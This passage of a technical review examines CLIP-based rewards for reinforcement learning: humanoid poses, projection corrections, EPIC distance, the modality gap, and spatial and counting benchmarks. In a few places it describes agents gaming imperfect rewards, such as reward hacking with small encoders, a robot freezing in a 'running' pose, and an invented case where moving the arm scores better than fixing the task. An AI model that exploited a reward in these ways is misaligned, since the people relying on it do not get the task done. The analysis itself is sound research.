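The percentages also need careful interpretation. For each pose, the team trained with four random seeds and kept the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. One of the authors then watched 100 attempts by that policy and estimated how much of each attempt the robot spent in the right pose. An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

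Choosing a checkpoint by CLIP reward is fair, since it uses no human labels and anyone applying the method could do the same. But the "100%" figure describes one policy per pose, and a hundred attempts by one policy are likely to look alike, so it doesn't measure how often training works. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge their rating procedure is basic and may be biased, and published videos so that others could judge.

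### A rerun on another humanoid

Luo, He and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the experiment in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* as a baseline for their own reward, which was based on an image generator. They used the same CLIP model but a different simulated humanoid, a different learning algorithm and 2 million training steps. Their sentences described "a person" instead of a robot. They paid 25 people unconnected to the project to judge whether a video of each trained policy matched its sentence.

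Most raters accepted the robot's lotus position and splits. On the simulator's own reward for standing, the CLIP-trained robot scored 247, compared with 288 for a robot trained directly on that reward. Attempts to make the robot kneel and to make a simulated dog stand failed.

So at least three poses carry over to another body, as judged by better raters. The failure at kneeling matters more than a failure at another pose would, because Rocamonde and colleagues used kneeling to test the effects of rendering and encoder size. The shorter training, the new wording or the different body could explain the failure. The baseline probably also got less tuning than the original, as baselines usually do.

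### Projecting onto the line between two sentences

A frame's embedding reflects the pose, but also the floor, the lighting and the camera angle. To reduce the influence of these other features, Rocamonde and colleagues propose goal-baseline regularization, the correction they used on MountainCar. The baseline sentence describes the neutral scene, and for the kneeling task it is "a humanoid robot".

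Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the current frame, each rescaled to length 1. Let $L$ be the straight line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and let $\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ be the point on that line nearest to $\mathbf{s}$. The reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2,$$

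where $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary cosine similarity. At $\alpha = 1$ only the frame's position along the line counts.

Pythagoras' theorem makes the values in between easier to understand. Write $d_\parallel$ for the distance from the goal to the frame's projection, measured along the line, and $d_\perp$ for the frame's distance from the line. Then

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[d_\parallel^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\, d_\perp^2\big].$$

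The method keeps the full distance along the line and shrinks the distance away from it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the squared distance away from the line counts for a quarter as much.

In an invented three-dimensional example, the baseline sentence is at (1, 0, 0), the goal sentence is at (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate depends only on the lighting.

| Frame | Embedding | $d_\parallel^2$ | $d_\perp^2$ | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 1 |
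|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly upright, normal lighting | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mostly kneeling, odd lighting | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Plain cosine similarity gives these frames the same score, because the odd lighting lowers the kneeling robot's score by exactly as much as kneeling raises it. The projection removes the penalty for lighting, but if the third number recorded whether the robot had fallen over, the projection would remove that information too. Rocamonde and colleagues can't be sure that the line captures everything relevant, so they tune $\alpha$, and most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

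The idea is similar to the delta features of Cui and colleagues, but it uses a pair of sentences instead of a pair of pictures. It helped most where the plain score was poor. On MountainCar with realistic textures, stronger projection made the score's shape resemble the slope of the hill, which is roughly what a learner needs. On kneeling, it brought the score closer to human labels, especially for small encoders. But it did not fix the three failed poses, where $\alpha = 0.2$ made little difference and larger values made the results worse. If CLIP's embeddings barely differ between crossed and uncrossed arms, projecting them onto another direction will not separate the two poses.

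### Making the simulator look more like a photograph

Plain rendering had made MountainCar impossible to learn, but it caused Rocamonde and colleagues a milder problem with the humanoid. In the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt successfully 36% of the time. More realistic colours for the robot and the background raised this to 91%. Then replacing the camera that followed the robot with a fixed one, tilted slightly downward, raised it to 100%.

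These changes affect only the score, not how the robot moves or what counts as kneeling, and they produced a gain of 64 percentage points. The gain fits the team's explanation for MountainCar, though the new colours could also help by making the limbs stand out from the floor. A real robot's camera produces realistic pictures, so this weakness mostly affects simulators.

They also tested CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. CLIP's score was highest with the pole upright, and training succeeded. They had to switch off the rule that ends an attempt when the pole falls. Under that rule, an agent given any positive reward learns to balance the pole, because longer attempts collect more reward, so success would not have been evidence about CLIP.

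### Measuring a reward without training a robot

Training a humanoid and rating its videos for every encoder is expensive. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore also compared encoders by their EPIC distance to human labels. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced this measure, whose name stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It takes a collection of states, computes two rewards for each, strips out differences that can't change which policy is best, and checks how well the remaining values correlate:

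$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_1),\,C(R_2)\big)}{2}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when one reward rises linearly with the other, and $C$ removes shaping terms. The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent in this sense, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposites.

For the humanoid, the formula becomes simpler. CLIP's score depends only on the state the robot has reached, and in that case $C$ just subtracts the average. The other reward is a person's label for the frame, 1 for kneeling and 0 for not kneeling. If a share $p$ of the frames show kneeling, then

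$$\rho = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sigma},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are CLIP's average scores for kneeling and other frames, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all frames. Suppose half the frames show kneeling, the averages are 0.30 and 0.26, and $\sigma$ is 0.04. Then the correlation is 0.5, and so is the EPIC distance.

The EPIC distance here measures whether kneeling frames score higher on average than the rest. It can't measure whether a half-kneeling robot scores higher than an upright one, because both are labelled 0. A low distance is therefore evidence that CLIP recognises the finished pose, but only indirect evidence that its score tracks progress toward that pose.

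Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent loses by following the wrong reward. With $R$ for the true reward and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, the loss is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

$K$ is at least 1 and grows when the tested states under-represent those the agents visit. The bound is very loose. For example, if the reward is 1 for kneeling and 0 otherwise, and the humanoid is kneeling in a quarter of the tested states, then $\|R\|_2$, the reward's root-mean-square size, is 0.5. Even with $K = 1$, the bound is then below the worst possible loss only when the distance is under 0.125, which requires a correlation above 0.97. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a mediocre encoder, and experiments have to test whether EPIC distance predicts success.

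### Only the largest encoder taught kneeling

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the robot to kneel using each of four CLIP models as the reward, with two seeds per model. From smallest to largest, the models were RN50, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14. The robot succeeded 0% of the time with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest, but the EPIC distance to human labels fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. From the EPIC distances alone, one could have predicted that the next model would be better, but not that the robot would succeed with it.

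Averages can improve gradually while behaviour changes suddenly, because an agent maximising the score looks for the highest-scoring pose. Suppose one encoder gives a low crouch 0.31 and kneeling 0.30, and a slightly better one gives them 0.31 and 0.32. The averages hardly change, but kneeling, the intended pose, now scores highest. Whatever the cause, the jump isn't an artefact of the 50% cut-off for success, since the raw ratings for the two largest models also differ starkly.

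The paper concludes that these rewards are "remarkably robust" once the encoder is large enough, but one task and two seeds per model are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Lindner and colleagues say they did not test the effect of size on other poses because the ratings cost too much, though they would expect similar results. They also report that behaviour resembling reward hacking appeared in early runs with smaller models and went away with larger ones. This raises the separate question of whether larger encoders make a score harder to exploit.

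The comparison has other weak points. RN50 has a different architecture from the other three and OpenAI trained it on different data, so it differs in more than size. The labelled frames all came from a training run guided by the largest model. If a smaller model gave its top score to an odd pose that this run never visited, its EPIC distance would not reflect that. A success rate of 0% could mean either that the score was wrong or that the learning algorithm failed to find the pose. Gleave and colleagues give this ambiguity as a reason for comparing rewards directly.

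Later papers seldom test the claim about the largest model, because many use smaller ones for their CLIP baselines. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), for example, uses a version of ViT-L/14, a size with which the humanoid never learned to kneel. A poor result with a smaller model may be weak evidence about ViT-bigG-14. Luo, He and colleagues did use ViT-bigG-14 in their rerun, and the humanoid failed to learn to kneel.

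Total size is also only a rough guide to a CLIP model's quality. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained CLIP models with many combinations of image and text encoder. For most image encoders, zero-shot performance fell once the text encoder grew past a certain size. They traced this to overfitting and fixed it by regularising the two encoders separately. They did not test rewards, but a sentence-based goal score depends on the same match between image and text.

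### Scoring a goal against other goals

A cosine similarity of 0.30 means little by itself, since one sentence may score higher than another on almost any picture. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, therefore compare the goal sentence with other sentences. With $c_l$ for the cosine similarity between the current frame and sentence $l$, they compute a softmax over a set of possible goals:

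$$p_l = \frac{\exp(c_l/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(c_{l'}/\tau)}.$$

The agent gets a reward of 1 when $p_l$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Exceeding the threshold also ends the attempt. The calculation of $p_l$ is the one CLIP was trained on, with alternative goals in place of the other captions in the batch.

Suppose the goal is "find the mug" and the frame scores 0.30 for the mug, 0.28 for a lamp and 0.25 for a chair. With a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01, the mug's share is 0.88, so a threshold of 0.8 would give a reward. If poor lighting lowered all three similarities by 0.05, the share would stay the same, which is an advantage over the plain cosine. But the share also depends on the alternatives. If they all name other objects, a frame of the mug sitting on a table may well earn the reward for "lift the mug".

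Baumli and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained agents to find, lift or move objects in Playhouse, a simulated home, and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. The agent took the goal sentence as an input, so one policy could handle many goals, and the team tested it on goals held out of training. The true reward rose with the CLIP reward during training, although a gap remained between them. They saw no reward hacking within their training budget.

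They also found that larger encoders gave better rewards. As the encoder grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the reward became more accurate on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings, and agents trained on it did better on the true task. Unlike the kneeling experiment, this comparison showed no single jump from failure to success. It used a different simulator, encoders and form of reward, so it supports the general trend that Rocamonde and colleagues report well.

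On the phone, a description of the result, such as "Screenshot of Gmail on Android", made a better reward than the command "Open Gmail". Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's training captions more often describe what a picture shows than what somebody should do.

Because the reward is 0 until the goal is reached and 1 afterwards, these agents never had to rely on how CLIP orders the states in between. The experiment shows that CLIP can recognise many finished tasks well enough to train agents, but it provides no evidence that CLIP's score tracks progress.

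### CLIP on top of a hand-written reward

More recent work tends to add CLIP's score to another reward. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, did this on nine humanoid tasks as a baseline for their own video-based method. They used ViT-H-14 and trained a small network to imitate its scores, since computing them at every step was too slow. These are the average returns over three seeds, where the maximum is 1,000:

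| Task | Task reward alone | With CLIP added |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 |
| Run | 648 | 15 |
| Climb stairs | 283 | 45 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 |
| Sit (simple) | 822 | 294 |
| Sit (hard) | 512 | 323 |
| Balance (simple) | 257 | 654 |
| Balance (hard) | 92 | 107 |

Many of these averages vary widely between seeds, but the collapse at running is far too large to be noise. Luo, Zhang and colleagues explain that running has no single correct pose, so a robot rewarded for how well each frame matches "running" does best by freezing in whichever position looks most like it. This doesn't explain the losses at sitting, a static pose much like the ones Rocamonde and colleagues taught. The smaller encoder may partly explain those losses.

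Robot arms have also been harder than poses. Luo, He and colleagues combined the CLIP score with a reward for success on ten tasks in Meta-World. The average success rate was 25%. The robot always closed the drawer and closed the door 80% of the time, but it never opened the door or closed the window. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots the same kind of score over an expert's attempt at a manipulation task. The curve follows only part of the expert's progress, which is the paper's reason for fine-tuning the encoder.

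Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added a small bonus to a driving agent's reward when the frame matched sentences describing safe driving. The share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 32% to 19% in the hardest of three settings but rose from 14% to 33% in the easiest. Some of the improvement in the hardest setting may come from cars that barely drove, since 29% of episodes there had no collision cost and almost no return, compared with 5% without the bonus.

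*Reward-Zero* (March 2026) comes closer to testing progress directly. It scored 13 of 18 steps correctly (72%). If the steps were independent, guessing would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time. The score rose at every stage in only two of the six episodes. Scoring captions of the frames instead got 12 steps right, one fewer. The clearer difference is speed, since *Reward-Zero* takes 5 milliseconds per frame and captioning takes 2 seconds. The encoder was ViT-B/32, which is small compared with those in the kneeling experiment, so a larger model might do better.

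In its training experiments, *Reward-Zero* adds this score to a hand-written dense reward. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk to a target faster and more reliably with the score than without it. But the hand-written reward already described the task, so the result can't show that CLIP would be enough on its own.

It isn't clear how much the CLIP score contributed. By default, the method's completion bonus switches on gradually around a score of 0.7. But similarity to the goal sentence has a weight of only 0.7 in the CLIP score. Unless the similarity to the first frame is negative, the score can reach 0.7 only if the current frame matches the sentence perfectly and has no similarity to the first frame. At a score of 0.1, the bonus would be about 0.25% of its full size. If the training runs kept the default threshold, the plain score must have provided most of the help and the bonus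 very little. A run without the hand-written reward would show what the CLIP reward can do alone.

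## The gap between image and text embeddings in CLIP

CLIP gives a photograph and its caption a low similarity, even though its training pulls such pairs together. In *Mitigate the Gap* (2024), Eslami and de Melo report an average cosine similarity of about 0.22 for matching pairs. An image of a humanoid kneeling perfectly can therefore score far below 1 against a text description of that goal. This happens because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap.

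Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap on 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. They scaled every embedding to length 1, then averaged the image embeddings to get $m$ and the caption embeddings to get $m_T$. The gap is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{gap} = m - m_T.$$

In CLIP, the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding had a length of 0.82, on a scale from 0 (identical averages) to 2 (the maximum). Similar gaps have been found in models that pair text with video or medical images. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that just two of the embedding's entries are enough to tell images from captions perfectly.

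### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the encoders' random starting weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of the embedding space. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. Different starting weights give different cones, so CLIP's image and text embeddings are already separated before training.

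Training then keeps the image and text embeddings apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings toward each other, the contrastive loss rose. They also trained two small CLIP models from scratch. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, so the starting weights explain only part of it.

The loss alone can separate the embeddings of two encoders, even when both process images. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, removed the gap that existed before training, and trained both encoders on the same 2,048 images. A linear classifier could then identify with perfect accuracy which encoder had produced an embedding. But the squared distance between the two encoders' average embeddings was 0.06, compared with 0.67 for the gap that Liang and colleagues measured in CLIP.

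Schrodi and colleagues argue that the main cause of the gap is that captions contain less information than images. The image encoder can't predict which details a caption will mention, so it can't match the caption's embedding exactly. Once matching pairs are as close as they can get, training can reduce the loss further only by pushing non-matching images and captions apart, which separates image embeddings from text embeddings.

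In tests on pictures of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes, the gap shrank as the captions listed more attributes. When the captions were complete, training closed even a large initial gap. With real photographs, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap. This is good evidence that missing information affects the size of the gap, though starting weights may still matter in short training runs.

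Larger encoders may not remove the underlying mismatch. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) used separate image and text encoders to compare similarities between images with similarities between their captions. The captions of two photographs of small birds on branches had a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the photographs had a cosine similarity of −0.06. Moving all the image embeddings by the same amount can't fix this disagreement. Gideoni and colleagues attribute it to the data and expect it to persist at any scale.

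### What a constant offset does to a reward

Let $x$ be the embedding of a camera frame, $t$ that of the goal sentence, and $m$ the average image embedding. Writing $x = m + x'$ gives

$$x\cdot t = m\cdot t + x'\cdot t.$$

The term $m\cdot t$ is the same for every frame. If the gap makes this term small, all the scores for that sentence are low, but their order doesn't change.

The gap can still affect the order slightly. If $m_T$ is the average text embedding and $t = m_T + t'$, the second term becomes $x'\cdot m_T + x'\cdot t'$. Here $x'\cdot m_T$ measures how well a frame matches captions in general, whatever the goal, and it probably varies little between frames of the same scene.

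The delta score of Adeniji and colleagues removes both averages. Subtracting the episode's first frame cancels $m$, and subtracting the opposite instruction cancels $m_T$. They still found the score very noisy. Cui and colleagues also used delta features in the kitchen, where CLIP did no better than chance with sentences, so a constant offset can't be the main reason that sentences failed there.

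The offset matters more when a program compares scores for different kinds of goals. In this invented example, the robot has both a sentence and a goal image for shutting a drawer:

| Frame | Similarity to sentence | Similarity to goal image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Drawer half shut | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.565 |
| Drawer shut | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The goal image and the sentence need different success thresholds. A threshold of 0.9 works for the image, but no frame reaches it with the sentence. Lowering it to 0.27 works for the sentence but lets even the open drawer pass with the image. Taking the higher of the two similarities would ignore the sentence. Averaging them, as *LaGEA* (2025) does for a robot arm, uses both, but the image similarity still accounts for three quarters of the rise in the average because it varies over a wider range here.

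This effect can be strong in searches of mixed collections. Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, used CLIP to search 2,500 images and 2,500 captions together. When the query was an image, the best-matching caption ranked 2,474th on average, behind nearly all the images.

The offset also varies between sentences, because $m\cdot t$ depends on $t$. This can bias the softmax that Baumli and colleagues use to compare the goal sentence with other goals. At a temperature of 0.01, if one sentence's offset is 0.02 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 7.4, whatever the frame shows. Baumli and colleagues keep the alternative sentences fixed throughout training, so this bias doesn't average out.

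Rescaling can put the scores in a more convenient range. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses CLIP's cosine similarity to reward a text generator for describing an image. It multiplies the similarity by 50 and subtracts 10, so 0.20 becomes 0 and 0.22 becomes 1. It uses the same constants for every image and text, so the rescaling doesn't correct for differences between them.

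### When episodes can end early

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose an episode ends when the agent shuts the drawer or a safety stop triggers, and otherwise runs for 100 steps. The numbers are again invented, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

| Behaviour | Steps | Average score | Total reward | Total after subtracting 0.30 per step |
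|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the drawer | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Hold the drawer almost shut | 100 | 0.27 | 27 | −3.0 |
| Trigger the safety stop | 2 | 0.20 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

With the plain score, the agent does best by never finishing the task of shutting the drawer. Subtracting 0.30 gives every step a negative reward, so the agent then does best by triggering the safety stop immediately instead of shutting the drawer.

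Making all episodes equally long solves this problem, as Rocamonde and colleagues did in their humanoid and CartPole experiments. Another solution is to reward the change in score from one step to the next, as *From Goal-Conditioned to Language-Conditioned Agents via Vision-Language Models* (2024) does. If the score starts at 0.22 and ends at 0.28, 0.27 and 0.20 for the three behaviours, the total rewards are 0.06, 0.05 and −0.02, which rank the behaviours correctly.

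A constant offset cancels exactly only if the change in score is a plain difference. *LaGEA* discounts the new score before subtracting the old one. With a discount of 0.99 and a constant offset of 0.5, the difference still contains −0.005 at every step, which slightly favours ending early. EPIC distance, which Rocamonde and colleagues used to compare encoders, ignores added constants, so it can't detect an offset problem.

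### CLIP never trains on pairs of images

When the goal is an image, both embeddings come from the image encoder, so the gap between image and text embeddings doesn't affect the score directly. But CLIP's loss compares images only with captions, and *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati et al., 2025) argues that this leaves distances between images poorly calibrated. Two images equally close to the caption "a photo of a cat" can be near each other or far apart.

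They tested this by turning an image into text, which they call modality inversion. They start with "a photo of" followed by an artificial word, then adjust that word's numerical representation until the embedding of the whole phrase is as close as possible to the image's. They then use the phrase's embedding as the query in a search for similar images.

The search scores are mean average precision, which reaches 100 when all the matching images rank first. Over 15 datasets, inversion raised the average score from 39.2 to 41.2 for a smaller CLIP model and from 52.0 to 55.3 for a larger one. Using the same inverted embeddings to classify images by category name lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 61.9% to 56.4%, so inversion doesn't simply produce better embeddings. Inversion also gave almost no benefit with SLIP, whose training, unlike CLIP's, compares images with each other.

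Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute this interpretation. They point out that in a space with $d$ dimensions, an image's similarities to $d$ captions with linearly independent embeddings determine its embedding, and so its distance from every other image. These distances are therefore not arbitrary, but they may still be poor measures of how similar two images are. If the caption embeddings lie in a narrow cone, small errors in the similarities can cause large errors in the recovered image embedding.

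The experiments are more persuasive. On an easy dataset of cats and dogs, CLIP scored 87.1 when searching with an image and 99.3 when searching with text. DINOv2, which was trained only on images, scored 81.8 on the same image-to-image search. An image of a cat can resemble an image of a dog in many ways that the category labels ignore, so a low score doesn't show that the embeddings are faulty.

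Herzog and Wang argue that inversion helps by reducing an image to its main object. They tried a simpler way to do this, projecting the embeddings onto only the directions in which the embeddings of ImageNet category names vary most. For the larger CLIP model, average precision was 53.7 with the original embeddings, 57.0 with inversion and 61.3 with this projection. The projection helped SigLIP 2, whose training includes an image-only objective, about as much as it helped the original SigLIP. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly disprove misalignment.

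Reducing an image to its main object would probably make a goal score worse, because an open drawer and a shut drawer are the same object. Herzog and Wang found a similar problem on driving scenes, where the projection lowered precision by 2.3 points for finding images with the same weather and by 1.0 point for the same time of day. Better image search is therefore weak evidence that a method will measure progress better.

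Robot videos provide more direct but mixed evidence. In Ma and colleagues' videos, CLIP's distance to the final frame rose when it should have fallen more often than any other tested encoder's. But MoCo, which is trained by comparing images with each other, did no better than ResNet50, which isn't, so this kind of training evidently doesn't guarantee that the distance will fall smoothly.

### Whether closing the gap helps

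Early results were mixed on whether a smaller gap is better. Liang and colleagues got their best accuracy on one image dataset by widening the gap and on another by narrowing it. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that models with larger gaps performed slightly better, but the relationship reversed once they controlled for factors such as model size. Simple corrections to trained models did not consistently improve performance.

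Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, explain much of this disagreement by how a program uses the embeddings. They tested several corrections on frozen CLIP and SigLIP encoders. A single direction accounted for at least 94% of the squared distance between the image and text averages. The table gives the change in performance, in points out of 100, after each correction:

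| Correction | Choosing a category name for an image | Searching images with text, or text with images | Searching a mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed offset along the gap direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Remove that direction, then rescale to length 1 | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Subtract the full image or text average, then rescale | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

Each use has a counterpart in rewards. Choosing a category name resembles comparing several goals for one frame, searching images with text resembles ranking frames for one sentence, and searching a mixed collection resembles combining image and text goals. If the results carry over, a gap correction would help most with mixed goals and could make a single-sentence reward worse. Subtracting the average image embedding from every frame's embedding can't change the ranking for one sentence, but rescaling the embeddings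 to unit length afterwards can, because it divides each frame's score by that frame's own embedding length.

Further training to close the gap can help or hurt performance, depending on the method. Fahim and colleagues added terms to CLIP's loss that spread the embeddings out and pull matching pairs closer. The squared gap was 0.08, compared with 0.66 with the ordinary loss, and performance improved on most of their tasks. Mistretta and colleagues closed the gap by fine-tuning at a high temperature, and the image search score fell to 27.0, compared with 39.3 after fine-tuning at the usual temperature.

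No published experiment seems to compare agents trained on the same CLIP reward with and without a correction for the gap alone. Rocamonde and colleagues' goal-baseline projection comes close because it probably closes much of the gap, but it also removes other differences between the frame and the sentence.

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) explicitly corrects for the gap. Mazzaglia and colleagues add random noise to video embeddings and train a small network to recover the originals. They then apply the network to sentence embeddings, on the assumption that these are like noisy versions of the matching video embeddings. A world model turns the result into target states, and the agent gets a reward for reaching them.

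Over 14 simulated tasks, this agent averaged 0.80 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1. The best agent without a world model, which was rewarded for similarity between video and sentence, averaged 0.41. Another agent, which had a world model but no gap correction, scored 0.70. It also computed its reward differently, so the 0.10 difference can't be attributed to the correction alone.

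## Tests of spatial relations, counts and small changes of state

Suppose a robot has to put a red block on a blue one. The goal sentence, "The red block is on the blue block", uses the same words as the sentence describing the opposite order, and the two finished stacks contain the same objects. An encoder that registers only which objects are present can't tell the stacks apart. If an encoder registers the order only weakly, it can tell them apart, but other things in the picture may affect the score more than the order does.

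In this invented example, the robot has built the wrong stack:

| Frame | Score for "red on blue" | Score for "blue on red" |
|---|---|---|
| Red on blue, arm over the stack | 0.281 | 0.279 |
| Blue on red, arm over the stack | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Blue on red, arm out of view | 0.294 | 0.296 |

With the arm in the same place, each sentence scores only 0.002 higher for the stack it describes. Moving the arm out of view adds 0.015 to both scores. A robot rewarded for "red on blue" would therefore gain over seven times as much by moving its arm out of view as by rebuilding the stack.

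The four scores for any two pictures and two sentences can be written as

$$s_{ic} = a_i + b_c \pm d,$$

with $+d$ when picture $i$ and sentence $c$ match and $-d$ when they don't. Each sentence scores higher for its own picture only if $2d$ is greater than the difference between $a_1$ and $a_2$. For the first and last frames in the table, $2d$ is 0.002 and that difference is 0.015.

### Benchmarks from 2022 to 2024

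*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests encoders on 400 sets of two photographs and two captions. The captions in a set use the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". The image score is the share of sets in which each caption scores higher with its own photograph than with the other. Scoring progress toward a text goal requires the same kind of comparison, between images against a fixed caption. The text score is the share of sets in which each photograph scores higher with its own caption, and the group score is the share that meet both conditions.

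| | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |

CLIP's image score could be below chance without CLIP getting word order backwards. If it ignored word order, the same photograph would score higher with both captions, and the image score would be zero. In some sets, both photographs come from one series, usually with the same people, background and lighting. These sets are the most like images from a fixed robot camera, and CLIP's image score on them was 0%, compared with 91% for people. Judging by the reported percentages, there were only 23 such sets.

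*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a much larger benchmark with more than 50,000 cases. In its main tests, the encoder chooses between two captions for one photograph, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 63% of the time on relations and 62% on which object has which attribute. On spatial relations alone, it averaged 56%. ARO tests a reward less directly than Winoground's image score does, because it varies the caption, while a robot's goal sentence stays the same as the images change.

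Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed household objects from a tripod, changing little between shots except the objects' positions. In one half of their What'sUp benchmark, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. CLIP ViT-B/32 picked the right caption out of four 31.0% of the time, and the larger ViT-L/14 26.1%. Guessing gives 25%, and people got 100% on a sample.

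To test whether the low accuracy came from captions that score highly with every picture, Kamath and colleagues subtracted each caption's average score over a large set of other photographs. Accuracy barely improved. Changing the wording helped in one case: two versions of CLIP could tell which object was "behind" the other only 52% of the time, but 67% of the time when the caption put the object "in the background", a much more common phrase in their training data.

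Kamath and colleagues also tested image embeddings without text. They took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted the embedding of the mug under the table, and added the embedding of a bowl under the table. If going from "under" to "on" shifts the embedding in the same direction for both objects, the result should be closest to the embedding of the bowl on the table. This happened 9% of the time, compared with 61% for an equivalent test with colours. The delta scores of Cui and colleagues rely on shared directions like these, so they may work better for changes of colour than for changes of position.

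*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced CountBench, which has 540 images of two to ten objects. Given nine captions that differed only in the number, CLIP ViT-B/32 picked the right one 31.67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its answers were off by 1.53 on average. *CountCLIP* (2024), a replication, measured 27.5% for the same model. An error of one matters if the goal is "three apples in the bowl", because a robot may stop after two.

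*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. If one image in such a pair were the goal, CLIP would give the other a nearly perfect score despite clear visual differences. The search shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are. It also didn't look for pairs that are similar in DINOv2 but not in CLIP.

They then sorted the differences into nine kinds and tested several CLIP-style encoders on 15 captioned pairs of each kind. The table gives the percentage of pairs matched correctly for four of them:

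| Encoder | Parameters (billions) | Orientation | Position | Count | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.4 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.4 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 |
| SigLIP | 0.9 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 5.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 66.7 |

*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger networks and datasets help with state and colour but not with the other seven kinds. The result for state is encouraging for robotics, since an open drawer and a shut one differ in state. But network size may not explain it, because MetaCLIP is as small as CLIP ViT-L/14 and did as well on state as EVA02. CLIP ViT-L/14 was also at a disadvantage, because most of the test came from pairs chosen because they confused that model.

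### Newer encoders

In most earlier benchmarks, the paired pictures differ in far more than the detail under test. Delisle and Perona (2026) calculate in *CompoSET* that 97% of pixels change on average. They used an image generator to make 1,776 pairs that differ in one respect, such as an object's colour, position or state, or the number of objects. Within these pairs, only 8% of pixels change on average, and one of the researchers checked every pair. CLIP may have missed a similarly small difference, between crossed and hanging arms, when it was the humanoid's only reward.

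All 22 of the contrastive encoders they tested scored at or below chance on CompoSET. These are the group scores, in percent, of the original CLIP and of SigLIP 2:

| Benchmark | CLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP 2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompoSET | 4.4 | 13.9 | 16.7 |
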